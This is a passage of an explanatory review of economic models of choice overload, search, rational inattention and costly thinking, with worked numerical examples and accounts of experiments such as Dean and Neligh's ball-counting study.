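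It is harder to tell why they gave up. De Lara and Dean calculated the probability a perfectly rational person would give to the menu having come from the better distribution, based on the values uncovered so far. People were more likely to have stopped when this probability was lower. After allowing for how many options they had seen, a drop from 50 to 25 per cent went with a rise of about 10 percentage points in their chance of having stopped. Poor early values also made people more likely to end up with the default, but this was clear mainly when the first better option came after at least eight others, which happened in few menus.

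People who had seen something better than the default were also more likely to have stopped. This is evidence against people deciding in advance how many options to examine, because someone who did that would stop at the same point whatever they found.

The evidence for rising costs is weaker. De Lara and Dean found that the chance of having stopped rose by about 3 percentage points with each option, but this chance is cumulative, so it cannot fall as the list goes on. A person with constant costs and the same small chance of quitting by mistake after every option would also produce this pattern. Random quitting would also produce partial searches and more defaults when the better option came late, but it would not explain why poor values made people stop sooner. People may also stop because waiting becomes more unpleasant, as it may have done in Brown and colleagues' job-search experiment.

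Overload was smaller in the control, as the learning model predicts, but this was because people took the default more often from menus of two. They took it about as often from the large menus as in the main version, whereas the model predicts that without learning they would take it less often. The better evidence for learning is that poor early values no longer made people significantly more likely to stop. Failure to start also played a larger part in the control, where it accounts for about 7 of the 16 points by which the default share rose.

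Even when the menu had only two options, some people uncovered the alternative, which was better than the default, and still kept the default. They may have misjudged the sum or not bothered to work it out. Some people who seemed to search may therefore have uncovered options without really examining them.

The default share also doesn't measure how well everyone else chose. Cao (2025), in *The Influence of Search Behavior on Perception and Decision-Making*, had 130 people sample noisy information about options before choosing one. People who first sampled many options and then narrowed their search made better choices for the effort they spent, but this advantage had faded once the menu reached 40 options. A default can even improve choices by raising the reservation utility, the lowest value a searcher will accept. Chadd, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay (2025) found evidence of this increase in *Choosing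 to search*. They also found that people who rejected the default tended to find better options, partly because people with high standards are more likely to reject it.

### Searching without any probabilities

The people in de Lara and Dean's experiment knew the possible distributions, but many shoppers have no idea how good the options are likely to be. In *Pandora's Box Reopened*, Auster and Che (2026) study a searcher who has no probabilities. Each box contains either a prize R or nothing, and she treats every combination of full and empty boxes as possible. She minimises her greatest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what she gets and what she would have got if she had known the contents of every box. If she maximised her worst-case payoff instead, she would never open a box, because in the worst case they are all empty.

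A searcher faces one box that is either empty or holds a prize of 10, and her search cost is 2. If she opens it with probability q, her expected regret is 2q when the box is empty, because opening it wastes the search cost, and 8(1 − q) when it is full, because leaving it closed forgoes a net gain of 8. Her maximum expected regret is lowest when the two are equal, at q = 0.8.

With more boxes she can also regret looking in the wrong place. Auster and Che prove that the worst case never needs more than one prize. Taking away all but the cheapest prize to reach doesn't change what a fully informed person would get, and it can only make the search longer or less successful. If all n boxes cost k, her best plan is to start with some probability Q, and then to open boxes in random order until she finds the prize or runs out. Her expected regret is Qnk if there is no prize. If there is one, she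 opens (n + 1)/2 boxes on average when one would have been enough, so her expected regret is

(1 − Q)(R − k) + Q(n − 1)k/2.

Setting this equal to Qnk gives

Q = (R − k) / (R + (n − 1)k/2).

So Q falls as n grows. The formula applies only while R is greater than (n + 1)k/2, the average cost of finding a prize that is certain to be there. If the menu is too large to meet this condition, she never starts searching.

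Auster and Che also solve a version in which she knows that every box has the same independent chance of holding a prize, but not what that chance is. For R = 10 and k = 2, the probabilities of starting are:

| Number of boxes | Any pattern of prizes possible | Same independent chance for every box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 62% | 74% |
| 8 | 47% | 62% |
| 10 | 0% | 55% |
| 20 | 0% | 19% |

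The decline is much more gradual when the chances are independent, so the complete withdrawal at ten boxes depends on how little she is willing to assume. A searcher who maximised expected utility could ignore the extra boxes, but someone trying to avoid regret could still regret missing a prize in one of them.

When the boxes differ in cost, she has a reason to start with the low-cost ones. Auster and Che prove that adding a box still never makes her more likely to start if the new box costs more than the lowest-cost one and the gaps between successive costs don't grow. Large differences in cost can help by showing her where to begin, so on a large menu she may search less if all the costs fall but become almost identical. Auster and Che suggest that recommendations could also help by showing her where to begin.

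In this model, overload occurs when people never start searching, which was rare in the main version of de Lara and Dean's experiment. But those participants knew the possible distributions, so the experiment doesn't test how people behave without that information. Auster and Che cite a 2025 study of online product recommendations in which purchases rose and then fell as the number of recommendations grew. The fall was largely because fewer people started to search. That fits their model, but decision avoidance and inference from menu size could also explain it.

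## What if the chooser pays for precision instead of paying per option?

In the usual search model, a chooser who pays k learns an option's utility exactly, and one who doesn't pay learns nothing. *Rational Inattention Lecture 1* (Dean, 2022) makes a similar point about consideration sets, which suit a choice among many simple options but not a choice between a few complicated ones. A person comparing two pension plans has already found both but could read about them for an hour or a month, and more reading lowers the chance of picking the wrong one. In another family of models, the cost depends on precision, so the chooser decides how precise to be instead of how many options to examine.

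### Why the cost is a logarithm

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start with the cost of narrowing things down. Suppose a chooser knows that the best option is somewhere in a group B and works out that it is in a smaller group A inside B. Let p be the probability of A given B. Ortega and Braun impose three axioms on the cost:

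- It depends only on p.
- It adds up over steps, so narrowing down in two stages costs the same as doing it all at once.
- It is higher when p is lower.

Write f(p) for the cost. Probabilities multiply over successive steps while costs add, so

f(pq) = f(p) + f(q).

If halving the possibilities costs 1, quartering them must cost 2, and cutting them to an eighth must cost 3. The third axiom settles the values in between. Take p = 0.2. Ten such steps leave a fraction 0.2¹⁰ of the possibilities, which is less than 23 halvings leave and more than 24 leave. Ten steps therefore cost between 23 and 24, and one step costs between 2.3 and 2.4. A hundred steps narrow the range to between 2.32 and 2.33. The range keeps shrinking around the logarithm of 5 to base 2. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, use this squeezing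 argument for a similar set of axioms. The only possible cost is

f(p) = −(1/β) ln p,

where β is the resource parameter. It converts information into units of utility, and a higher β makes information cheaper.

The second axiom is the most demanding. Suppose a chooser can only draw options at random until one falls in the target group, and each draw costs k. This takes 1/p draws on average, so the expected cost is k/p. That satisfies the first and third axioms but violates the second, because narrowing the options to a tenth and then to a tenth of that costs 10k + 10k = 20k, while doing it in one stage costs 100k. Under the axioms, the cost is instead proportional to the logarithm of the average number of draws, as Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Going from 10 draws to 100 then costs the same as going from 1 to 10. This makes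 sense for someone who can rule out whole groups of options with a single question, but less so for Pandora, who has to open her boxes one by one.

### The choice rule

Without any thought, the chooser would take option x with probability p₀(x). This is the chooser's prior habit, and thinking changes it to p(x). By the formula above, singling out x would have cost −ln p₀(x)/β at the start and costs −ln p(x)/β afterwards. The difference, ln(p(x)/p₀(x))/β, is what the chooser has spent on x. Its average over the final choice is the relative entropy between p and p₀, divided by β. Ortega and Braun's chooser picks p to maximise expected utility minus this cost:

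Σ p(x)u(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p₀(x)).

The solution is

p(x) = p₀(x)·exp(βu(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(x)·exp(βu(x)).

Substituting the solution into the objective shows that, for any p, the objective equals (ln Z)/β minus 1/β times the relative entropy between p and the solution. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the solution is the unique best choice, and its net value is (ln Z)/β.

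Suppose three options have utilities 1, 0 and 0, the chooser's prior habit is to take them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and β is 2. Multiplying each prior probability by exp(2u) gives 1.48, 0.3 and 0.5. Dividing these by their sum, 2.28, gives choice probabilities of about 0.65, 0.13 and 0.22. Expected utility is 0.65, the cost is 0.24 and the net value is 0.41.

Making sure of getting the first option would cost (ln 5)/2, or 0.80, and leave a net value of 0.20. Following habit without thinking has the same net value. The best plan is in between because the last bit of certainty adds more cost than value.

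| β | Probability of the best option | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

At β = 0 the chooser follows habit, and as β grows the choice approaches the standard model's. The cost rises at first because the chooser buys more precision. It then falls because there is little precision left to buy and the price keeps dropping. (Ortega and Braun also allow a negative β, which favours bad outcomes, and use it to describe pessimistic beliefs.)

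The choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and u. Multiplying all the stakes by ten should therefore have the same effect on behaviour as multiplying β by ten, which experimenters can test.

### β as a number of draws

Ortega and Braun connect their rule to search by imagining a person who draws m options at random from p₀ and keeps the best. One draw reproduces the prior habit, and many draws almost always include the best option, so m behaves much like β. In the example, the person finds the first option with probability 1 − 0.8ᵐ. Setting β to 1, 2 or 5 gives the same probability as about 2.3, 4.7 or 16 draws.

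The two rules correspond only loosely. Ortega and Braun prove that the difference between them shrinks exponentially as β and m grow together, but the rules would have to converge anyway, because both end up choosing the best option almost every time. With few draws they can differ, since the best of m draws depends only on how the options rank, while the choice rule also depends on how far apart their utilities are. When utilities vary continuously, the rules match exactly if an option's utility is the logarithm of the share of options it beats and β equals m − 1.

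Another kind of search, described by Ortega and colleagues, produces the choice rule exactly. The chooser draws an option from p₀ and accepts it with probability exp(β(u(x) − u\*)), where u\* is the highest utility available. If they reject it, they draw again. In the example, they always accept the best option and accept each of the others 13.5 per cent of the time, so they need 3.2 draws on average. This is satisficing without a sharp aspiration level. The chooser never compares all the options or solves the maximisation problem, which matters for the question of who decides how much to think.

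The chooser needs some idea of how good the best option could be. If they set the target u\* too high, the choice probabilities stay the same but the search takes longer. With a target of 2 instead of 1, the average search rises from 3.2 draws to 24.

### Buying information about uncertain values

Ortega and Braun's chooser has fixed utilities and pays to move away from habit. The economist Christopher Sims introduced a different theory, rational inattention, in papers of 1998 and 2003. In it, the chooser doesn't know what the options are worth and pays to find out. They start with beliefs about the possible states of the world, choose a signal to receive, and then take the option that looks best. The signal can be about anything and as noisy as the chooser likes.

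The usual cost is the average reduction in entropy, divided by β. Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. For states with probabilities q₁, q₂, …, it is −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, which is zero when one state is certain and highest when all the states are equally likely. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, explain that this cost is proportional to the average number of yes-or-no questions a person would have to ask to get the information.

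Suppose one of two pension plans is worth 1 and the other 0, each is equally likely to be the better one, and β is 2. Guessing earns 0.5 on average. Finding out for certain costs (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, and nets 0.65. The chooser does best by studying until the chance of being right is 88 per cent, which costs 0.16 and nets 0.72.

Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy always has the same form. If the options turn out to have utilities u₁, u₂ and so on, the chooser takes option i with probability

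p₀(i)·exp(βuᵢ) / Σ p₀(j)·exp(βuⱼ).

This is Ortega and Braun's rule, except that the optimisation now determines p₀(i), which is how often the chooser takes option i on average over all the states. The chooser picks the p₀ that maximises the expected value of (ln Z)/β, the same net value as before. An option that looks unpromising enough gets a p₀ of zero, so the chooser never takes it, even in states where it is the best. The options that remain resemble a consideration set, except that the chooser knows the excluded options exist and has decided they aren't worth investigating.

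If the options look alike beforehand, every p₀(i) is equal and cancels out. This leaves the logit formula, in which each option's probability is proportional to exp(βuᵢ). Economists use logit more than almost any other model of random choice. They usually justify it by assuming that utilities contain random noise with a particular "extreme value" distribution. Matějka and McKay note that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason for that distribution. Costly information leads to the same formula without assuming this noise.

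### Red buses and blue buses

Under logit, the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. The economist Gérard Debreu objected to this property in 1960, and the standard illustration uses buses. A traveller takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Under logit, the train and the red bus must stay equally likely, and the blue bus must be as likely as the red one, so each gets a third. A more sensible prediction is that the train keeps its half and each bus gets a quarter.

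Ortega and Braun reply that changing the menu can change p₀, and possibly β as well. If the traveller habitually takes a bus half the time, the red and blue buses get a quarter each and the train keeps its half. Ortega and colleagues also show that splitting an option into parts that share its prior probability leaves the effort of choosing unchanged. But their theory takes p₀ as given, so it allows the sensible answer without predicting it. A p₀ of a third for each option would be just as acceptable.

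Matějka and McKay prove that under rational inattention, a chooser who knows beforehand that two options always have the same value treats them as one. Adding the duplicate therefore doesn't change the probability of choosing any other option. The ratio between two options' choice probabilities stays constant only as long as the chooser's beliefs do.

They also study buses that are merely similar. The train is worth ½ for certain, and each bus is worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, with equal chance. Solving their model for β = 2.5 gives these average probabilities for different correlations between the speeds of the buses:

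| Correlation between the buses | Each bus, free information | Train, free information | Each bus, costly information | Train, costly information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 38% | 32% | 35% |
| 0 | 38% | 25% | 42% | 15% |
| −0.5 | 44% | 12% | 50% | 0% |

At a correlation of −0.5, both buses are slow one time in eight, and the train would then be the best choice. The traveller still never takes it, because usually one bus is fast and the other slow, and it is better to put all the effort into telling them apart.

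Adding an option can even make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which random utility models rule out. If the new option is excellent in some states and terrible in others, the chooser has a reason to find out which state they are in. They may then discover that an option they used to ignore is the best one.

### Two conditions for any information cost

All these predictions assume the entropy cost. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, drop that assumption and work out when choices are consistent with some information cost, whatever its form. They use the probability of each choice in each state, which an experimenter can estimate by giving the same person the same problem many times.

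Their first condition is that no other option was better than the chosen one, given what the person had learned. To test this for an option a, the experimenter works out how likely each state was when the person chose a. Given those probabilities, no other option should have a higher expected utility than a.

The second condition concerns several problems together. No reshuffling of attention across the problems should raise the total payoff before costs. In an example from Caplin and Dean, there are two equally likely states and two problems:

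- In problem A, the right choice pays 10 in state 1 and 20 in state 2. The person is right two-thirds of the time in each state.
- In problem B, the right choice pays 10 in either state. The person is right three-quarters of the time.

A wrong choice pays nothing. The average payoffs are 10 in A and 7.5 in B, for a total of 17.5. If the person had used the more accurate strategy in A and the less accurate one in B, the average payoffs would have been 11.25 and 6.67, for a total of 17.92. The cost of attention would have been the same because the two strategies would have been the same.

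No cost function can explain this behaviour. The person didn't use the more accurate strategy in A, where it would have earned 1.25 more, so its extra cost must be at least 1.25. But they did use it in B, where it earned only 0.83 more, so its extra cost must be at most 0.83. When choices do satisfy the condition, the same reasoning gives upper and lower limits on the difference in cost.

Caplin and Dean prove that the two conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, so data that satisfy both always fit some information cost. The test therefore covers search and noisy signals as well as entropy, but passing it doesn't show which kind of cost the person faced. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that the second condition is a special case of the general axiom of revealed preference, which economists use to test whether purchases are consistent with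 maximising utility.

### Counting red balls

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested both the general theory and the entropy cost. Students at New York University and Columbia looked at screens of 100 red and blue balls and chose between options whose payoffs depended on the number of red ones. There was no time limit, so anyone could have got the answer right by counting, but very few did. They had to stay until everyone else was done, so their mistakes probably reflect the effort of counting more than the value of their time. Each student repeated each problem 50 to 75 times. In two of the four experiments, they earned points that raised their chance of a cash prize, which removes the effect of risk aversion under expected utility.

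The first experiment, with 28 students, tested whether a new option can make an old one more popular. There were either 49 or 51 red balls. Option a always paid 50 points. Option b paid 30 or 40 points with 49 red balls, and 52 or 55 points with 51, depending on the group. Option b offered so little extra that the balls were hardly worth counting. The experimenters then added option c, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. The share choosing b rose from 28 to 56 per cent when there were 51 red balls, but hardly changed when there were 49 and b was the wrong choice. This is strong evidence against random utility, and against theories in which people perceive the balls with a fixed amount of noise.

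In the second experiment, 52 students had to say which of the two numbers they were looking at. The reward for a correct answer was 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize. For this task, Caplin and Dean's conditions require only that people do no worse than guessing and that accuracy never falls as the reward rises. Average accuracy rose from 67 per cent at 5 points to 75 per cent at 95, and 81 per cent of the students showed no statistically significant violation of either condition. This test is fairly easy to pass because it counts unclear cases in the theory's favour. But the rise in accuracy rules out one version of rational inattention, in which people have a fixed capacity for information and use all of it whatever the stakes.

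The entropy cost fit the data poorly. It implies that the log odds of being right are proportional to the reward. Accuracy at 5 points was 67 per cent, which is odds of about 2 to 1, so at 40 points the odds should be about 2⁸ to 1 and accuracy should be above 99 per cent. To fit the average accuracy at both ends of the range, β would have to be about 12 times as high at 5 points as at 95.

Averages exaggerate the problem because they mix people who count carefully for any reward with people who never bother. So Dean and Neligh also compared each student's accuracy at different rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly less than the entropy cost predicts, and in 8 it rose significantly more. In *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, Caplin and Dean (2013) also found that people responded too little to incentives.

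The third experiment varied how likely each state was at the start. With an entropy cost, a person's starting beliefs should not affect how sure they are when they choose, as long as they look at all. Suppose someone who starts from even odds looks at the screen until they are 70 per cent sure. If the experimenter tells them beforehand that one answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, they should still look until they are 70 per cent sure. If it has a 75 per cent chance, they should give that answer every time without looking. In the 75 per cent case, 46 per cent of the students who should have stopped looking gave the same answer every time, compared with 10 per cent of those who should have gone on. The difference was in the predicted direction, but more than half of the first group didn't follow the prediction, and the groups were small, with 15 and 10 students.

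In the last experiment, 23 students earned $10 for saying correctly whether more than 50 balls were red. The number of red balls ranged from 41 to 60. Under the entropy cost, telling 50 from 51 is no harder than telling 41 from 60, because the cost depends only on probabilities, not on how similar two states look. But each extra ball away from 50 raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, had shown that this insensitivity to similarity distinguishes the entropy cost from a broader class of information costs, so the result contradicts the entropy cost's defining property.

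### Repairing the cost function

One repair is to raise the entropy cost to a power, so that the cost rises faster with precision and people respond less to higher stakes. Another, from Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford, is to group similar states into overlapping neighbourhoods and add a cost for telling apart states in the same neighbourhood.

Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 5*, reports how well these versions fit the second and fourth experiments together, using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. It is 1,681 for the plain entropy cost, 722 with neighbourhoods, and 423 with neighbourhoods and a power. Replacing the power with a more flexible form of entropy lowers it further, to 397.

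These are large improvements, but the estimated power varies from 4.2 in the experiment on rewards to 0.9 in the experiment on similar states. A power of 1 would leave the entropy cost unchanged. The estimate from both experiments together is 2.0. So the repaired model describes each set of choices well, but estimates from one experiment would poorly predict choices in the other.

Other studies have tested whether people choose the right amount of attention. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, measured how much people would pay to make a task less demanding. People offered more when accuracy earned them more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly understood their own attention costs. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used millions of online chess moves, where time spent on one move leaves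 less for the rest. Strong players divided their time about as well as the theory requires, while weaker players spent too long on moves. They also departed from the theory when short of time. Optimal attention may therefore be partly a skill that people acquire in a familiar setting.

### The same information in a harder sum

Another limitation, which neighbourhoods don't address, is that the entropy cost depends on how uncertain a value is but not on how hard it is to work out. In the experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin, the simple and complex sums had the same distribution of values, so learning the value of either kind reduces entropy by the same amount. Yet students missed the best option more often when the sums were complex.

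The model can fit this difference only with a lower β for the complex sums. In the example of the two pension plans, a β of 2 gives 88 per cent accuracy. If harder paperwork lowered accuracy to 73 per cent, the analyst would have to reduce β to 1. Ortega and Braun's physical analogy is consistent with a β that varies this way. They compare setting a coin, a door and a train to one of two positions, which fixes the same amount of information but takes very different amounts of work. β then depends on the problem as well as the chooser, so an analyst who has estimated it from easy sums can't predict choices among hard ones without a separate measure of difficulty.

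A menu that mixes easy and hard sums is even harder to model, because no single β applies to it. Many of the students started with the simple sums, but a rationally inattentive chooser with a single β and the same distribution for every sum would have no reason to do so.

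## What if thinking itself is costly, and who decides how much to think?

Two calculations can have equally uncertain answers even though one takes far more work. This difference between uncertainty and work is clearest when the chooser already has every relevant fact. Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) describes a choice between $100 and a payment that depends on a 500-digit number, which is nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The chooser can see all 500 digits but still has to work out whether the number is prime to know which option is better.

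Under standard expected utility theory this can't happen, because the chooser knows everything that follows from what they know, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. Lipman drops it using the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's idea of "impossible possible worlds". The chooser gives some probability to logically contradictory states, such as one in which a composite number is prime, and rules them out by thinking.

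Computation then has value, as information does. If the chooser gives the number an even chance of being prime, each option is worth $100 on average. Someone who knew the answer would get $200 half the time and $100 otherwise, or $150 on average, so working it out is worth up to $50.

The cost of computation is harder to model. If a question about a number has two equally likely answers, the entropy cost of finding the right one is the same whether the number has 3 digits or 500, so the modeller has to describe the method the chooser uses to find it.

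### Choosing an algorithm

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, let the chooser pick an algorithm instead of an option. The algorithm M receives an input t and produces an action. It also has a complexity C, which can stand for its running time, the memory it uses, its length or even the difficulty of thinking of it. The chooser picks the M with the highest expected utility,

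Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, M(s, t), C(M, s, t)),

where s is the state of the world and M(s, t) is the action. The chooser may not know how fast or reliable an algorithm is, so it can be quick and correct in some states and slow or wrong in others. Some of these states are impossible worlds too, since the running time of an algorithm on a given number is a mathematical fact.

In the main example, the chooser has to say whether a number is prime. A right answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. If the chooser is right with probability q, answering earns 2,000q − 1,000 dollars on average. Guessing by coin flip earns nothing on average, so passing is slightly better. A chooser who knows the answer for certain earns $999 more by answering than by passing.

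Without a computer, the chooser could divide the number by every prime up to its square root. If the number is prime and close to 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion), this takes about 82,000 divisions. At ten seconds each, they would take about 228 hours, so the work isn't worthwhile for anyone who values an hour at more than about $4.40.

But algorithms that need much less computation may also beat passing. Only about 3.7 per cent of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ are prime. Saying "not prime" without looking at the number earns, on average, about $925 if someone picked it at random from this range, but nothing if they made sure that it is prime half the time.

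Halpern and Pass also discuss a version with a deadline. A right answer is worth 10 points and passing is worth 1, but the chooser loses 10 points if the algorithm needs more than 2²⁰ steps. They suggest that when primes and non-primes are equally likely, the best algorithm the chooser knows is unlikely to be worth much more than 1 point, because it will often have to pass.

That is too pessimistic unless someone has selected difficult non-primes. About 76 per cent of the non-primes below 2⁴⁰ are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which the chooser can check in seconds. A chooser who says "not prime" if one of these divides the number and "prime" otherwise is right 88 per cent of the time and earns about $760 in the dollar version. The cost of thinking therefore depends on the particular numbers as well as the kind of problem.

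It also matters when the chooser picks the algorithm. If they pick it after seeing the number, they can choose between one that just prints "prime" and one that just prints "not prime". Both are instant and one of them is correct, so the cost of computation seems to vanish, but the chooser is still uncertain which one is correct.

With this model, Halpern and Pass can also put a value on facts that only make a calculation easier. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth $1,000,000, and its combination is a string of 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret itself, so the usual calculation values them at zero. But a person with time to try 2²⁰ combinations has about a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe without those digits, and is certain to open it with them. Learning them therefore raises the expected payoff from about $1 to $1,000,000.

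### Staying put and stopping early

People often keep what they have when something better is available. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found this status quo bias among professors at Harvard, where older staff who already had a health plan joined a new one much less often than new staff did. One of their explanations was the effort of comparing plans, which Halpern and Pass build into their model. In the model, the chooser has already analysed the current plan by using it, but analysing any other takes further effort.

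Suppose a professor's current plan is worth 8. A new plan is worth 10 with probability 0.4 and 5 otherwise, and analysing it to find out costs 1. The analysis would gain the professor 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average, which is less than it costs, so it isn't worth doing. A new colleague with no plan has to analyse at least one plan, and may well start with the new one. If it turns out to be worth 10, the colleague will take it and the professor won't, although they would rank the plans identically.

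Samuelson and Zeckhauser sometimes found a stronger status quo bias when there were more alternatives. Halpern and Pass can explain this only by also assuming that starting the analysis costs more when there are more plans. Without that assumption, they would face the problem that de Lara and Dean identified in search, where a constant cost per option can't produce choice overload.

In the model, the chooser also gives too much weight to early evidence. The chooser must guess a hidden digit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Signals arrive one at a time, and each is right with probability ρ. Each signal costs c to read, and a correct guess is worth 1. With ρ = 0.7 and c = 0.03, the best rule is to stop once one answer is two signals ahead. The chooser then reads 3.4 signals on average, guesses right 84 per cent of the time and nets 0.741. Waiting for a lead of three would raise accuracy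 to 93 per cent, but would take 6.4 signals on average and net 0.735. A chooser whose first two signals both indicate 1 therefore stops and guesses 1, even if the next ten would all have indicated 0.

Two people can be offered the same evidence and end up further apart. Suppose Ann has already seen one signal for 1 and Bob one for 0, and both are then offered the sequence 1, 0, 0, 0. After the first new signal, Ann has two signals for 1 and none for 0, so she stops and guesses 1. Bob has one for each, so he reads two more and guesses 0. If Ann had read all four, she would have guessed 0 too.

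Ann and Bob are each 84 per cent sure, which is correct given what they have read. The model therefore explains why people might skip later evidence, but not why they would discount evidence they have already taken in.

Halpern and Pass deliberately leave the complexity function unspecified, which makes the model easy to apply and hard to refute, since a modeller can usually find a cost that fits. The chooser also needs to know how likely each algorithm is to finish on time and give the right answer. They acknowledge that working out these probabilities also takes computation.

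### How far ahead to look

Diasakos (2009), in *Complexity and Bounded Rationality in Individual Decision Problems*, infers the cost of thinking from choices instead of assuming it. The chooser faces a decision tree, in which their own decisions alternate with chance events, and looks only t steps ahead. Within those t steps they see every payoff and plan perfectly. Beyond them they know the worst that could follow from each plan, and they expect something between the worst and the best. If V(t) is the value of the best plan at foresight t, and C(t) is the cost of looking that far, the chooser behaves as if maximising

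V(t) − C(t).

In Diasakos's example, the chooser starts with three branches. The upper one pays a sure 5 and the lower one pays 1. The middle one leads to a coin flip, and the chooser then has to go up or down without seeing how the coin landed. Going down pays 5 either way. Going up pays 10 if the coin landed heads. If it landed tails, a second flip leads either to a payoff of 5 or to a final choice between 20 and 5. The best plan is to take the middle branch, go up, and take the 20 if the chance comes. It is worth

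½ × 10 + ½ × (½ × 5 + ½ × 20) = 45/4 = 11.25.

A chooser who expects the worst from everything they can't see would value the tree as follows:

| Steps ahead | Value of the best plan | What the extra step adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | – |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 11.25 | 3.75 |

A chooser who looks one step ahead sees nothing better than the sure 5, and so may take it. Looking all the way to the end would have gained 25/4, or 6.25. Diasakos concludes that the added cost of thinking is 25/4. Under the model's inequalities, however, this is only the minimum, since a chooser with an added cost of 100 would also take the 5.

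Other choices imply smaller losses. If a chooser takes the middle branch and plans to go up but not to take the 20, their plan is worth at least 7.5, so they lose at most 3.75 by not looking further.

In general, a chooser who stops at foresight t reveals two limits on the cost of thinking. The next step must cost at least as much as it would have gained, and the last step taken must have cost no more than it gained. An experimenter can tighten the limits by changing the payoffs. If the 20 in the example becomes x, full foresight is worth 6.25 + x/4. Suppose the chooser still takes the sure 5 when x is 34, but follows the full plan when x is 36. Full foresight gains 9.75 in the first case and 10.25 in the second, so the added cost of thinking is about 10. (This assumes that the chooser keeps expecting the worst from what they can't see.)

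The model is falsifiable because the cost, however large, is finite. If the gain from looking further keeps rising while everything else stays the same, the chooser must eventually look further. People who switched from the middle branch back to the sure 5 as x rose would contradict the model.

In Diasakos's model, however, multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the choice, because the cost is a proportion of the plan's value, and that proportion depends on how far ahead the chooser looks. If all the payoffs are ten times as large, the chooser who took 5 over 11.25 will take 50 over 112.5. With a fixed cost of 10, the chooser would take the 112.5 instead, because full foresight would now gain 62.5. Dean and Neligh's ball-counting experiment suggests that the truth lies between the two. Higher rewards raised accuracy, which a proportional cost would not predict, but by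 much less than a constant cost of information would predict.

The test has a deeper problem. A chooser who looks one step ahead can't see that x has risen from 34 to 36, so they have no reason to look further. To choose the best t, they would already have to know V(4), which they can learn only by doing the thinking. Diasakos's chooser only behaves as if they had compared the different depths. The experimenter could tell people that a large prize lies somewhere in the tree, but that would also change what they expect from the branches they haven't explored.

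### Costs that show up in preferences between menus

Another way to infer thinking costs is to ask people which menu they would like to choose from later. *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation* (Ergin and Sarver 2010) models a chooser who is unsure of their own tastes and can clarify them by thinking. Suppose a coin flip will decide whether a diner goes to a seafood restaurant, which serves tuna and salmon, or a steak restaurant, which serves filet mignon and ribeye. The diner can either choose a dish for each restaurant now or wait for the coin to land. If thinking is free, the two options are equally good.

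Suppose that thinking about one restaurant's dishes costs 1 and improves the meal there by 3. A diner who waits thinks about one restaurant and gains 2. A diner who orders in advance thinks about both, but each order has only a half chance of mattering, so the total gain is 2 × (1.5 − 1) = 1. The diner should therefore wait. Ergin and Sarver call this aversion to contingent planning. In symbols, if the chooser likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then

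A ≽ αA + (1 − α)B,

where the right-hand side stands for making a plan for both menus before knowing which will apply. They prove that preferences with this property, together with some more technical ones, fit a chooser who picks the best way to think, net of its cost. The formula resembles rational inattention, but the chooser is learning about their own tastes, and the costs come from the preferences themselves.

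This chooser never prefers a smaller menu, because they can ignore the extra options. Ortoleva (2008), in *The Price of Flexibility*, models people who sometimes do. One phone company offers 3 plans, another offers the same 3 and 3 more, and a third offers 40, including those 6. A customer may like the second company best, because 3 plans give too little choice and 40 are too much work. In the model, a menu's value is what its contents are worth minus an expected thinking cost, which is zero for a menu of one. A chooser is thinking-averse if they prefer a single option to a menu whenever they would do so if thinking were free.

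In a 2006 experiment by Salgado that Ortoleva describes, people had to choose from 50 lotteries, but could first ask a computer to replace them with 5 drawn at random, sight unseen. Forty-eight per cent asked for the smaller menu, compared with 32 per cent when there were 25 lotteries instead of 50. The chooser in Ergin and Sarver's model would never strictly prefer the computer's offer, because they could keep all 50 and look at any 5 of them. Many people apparently don't find it so easy to ignore options. Fear of regret doesn't seem to be the reason, since people behaved in much the same way whether or not they would later learn which lottery was best.

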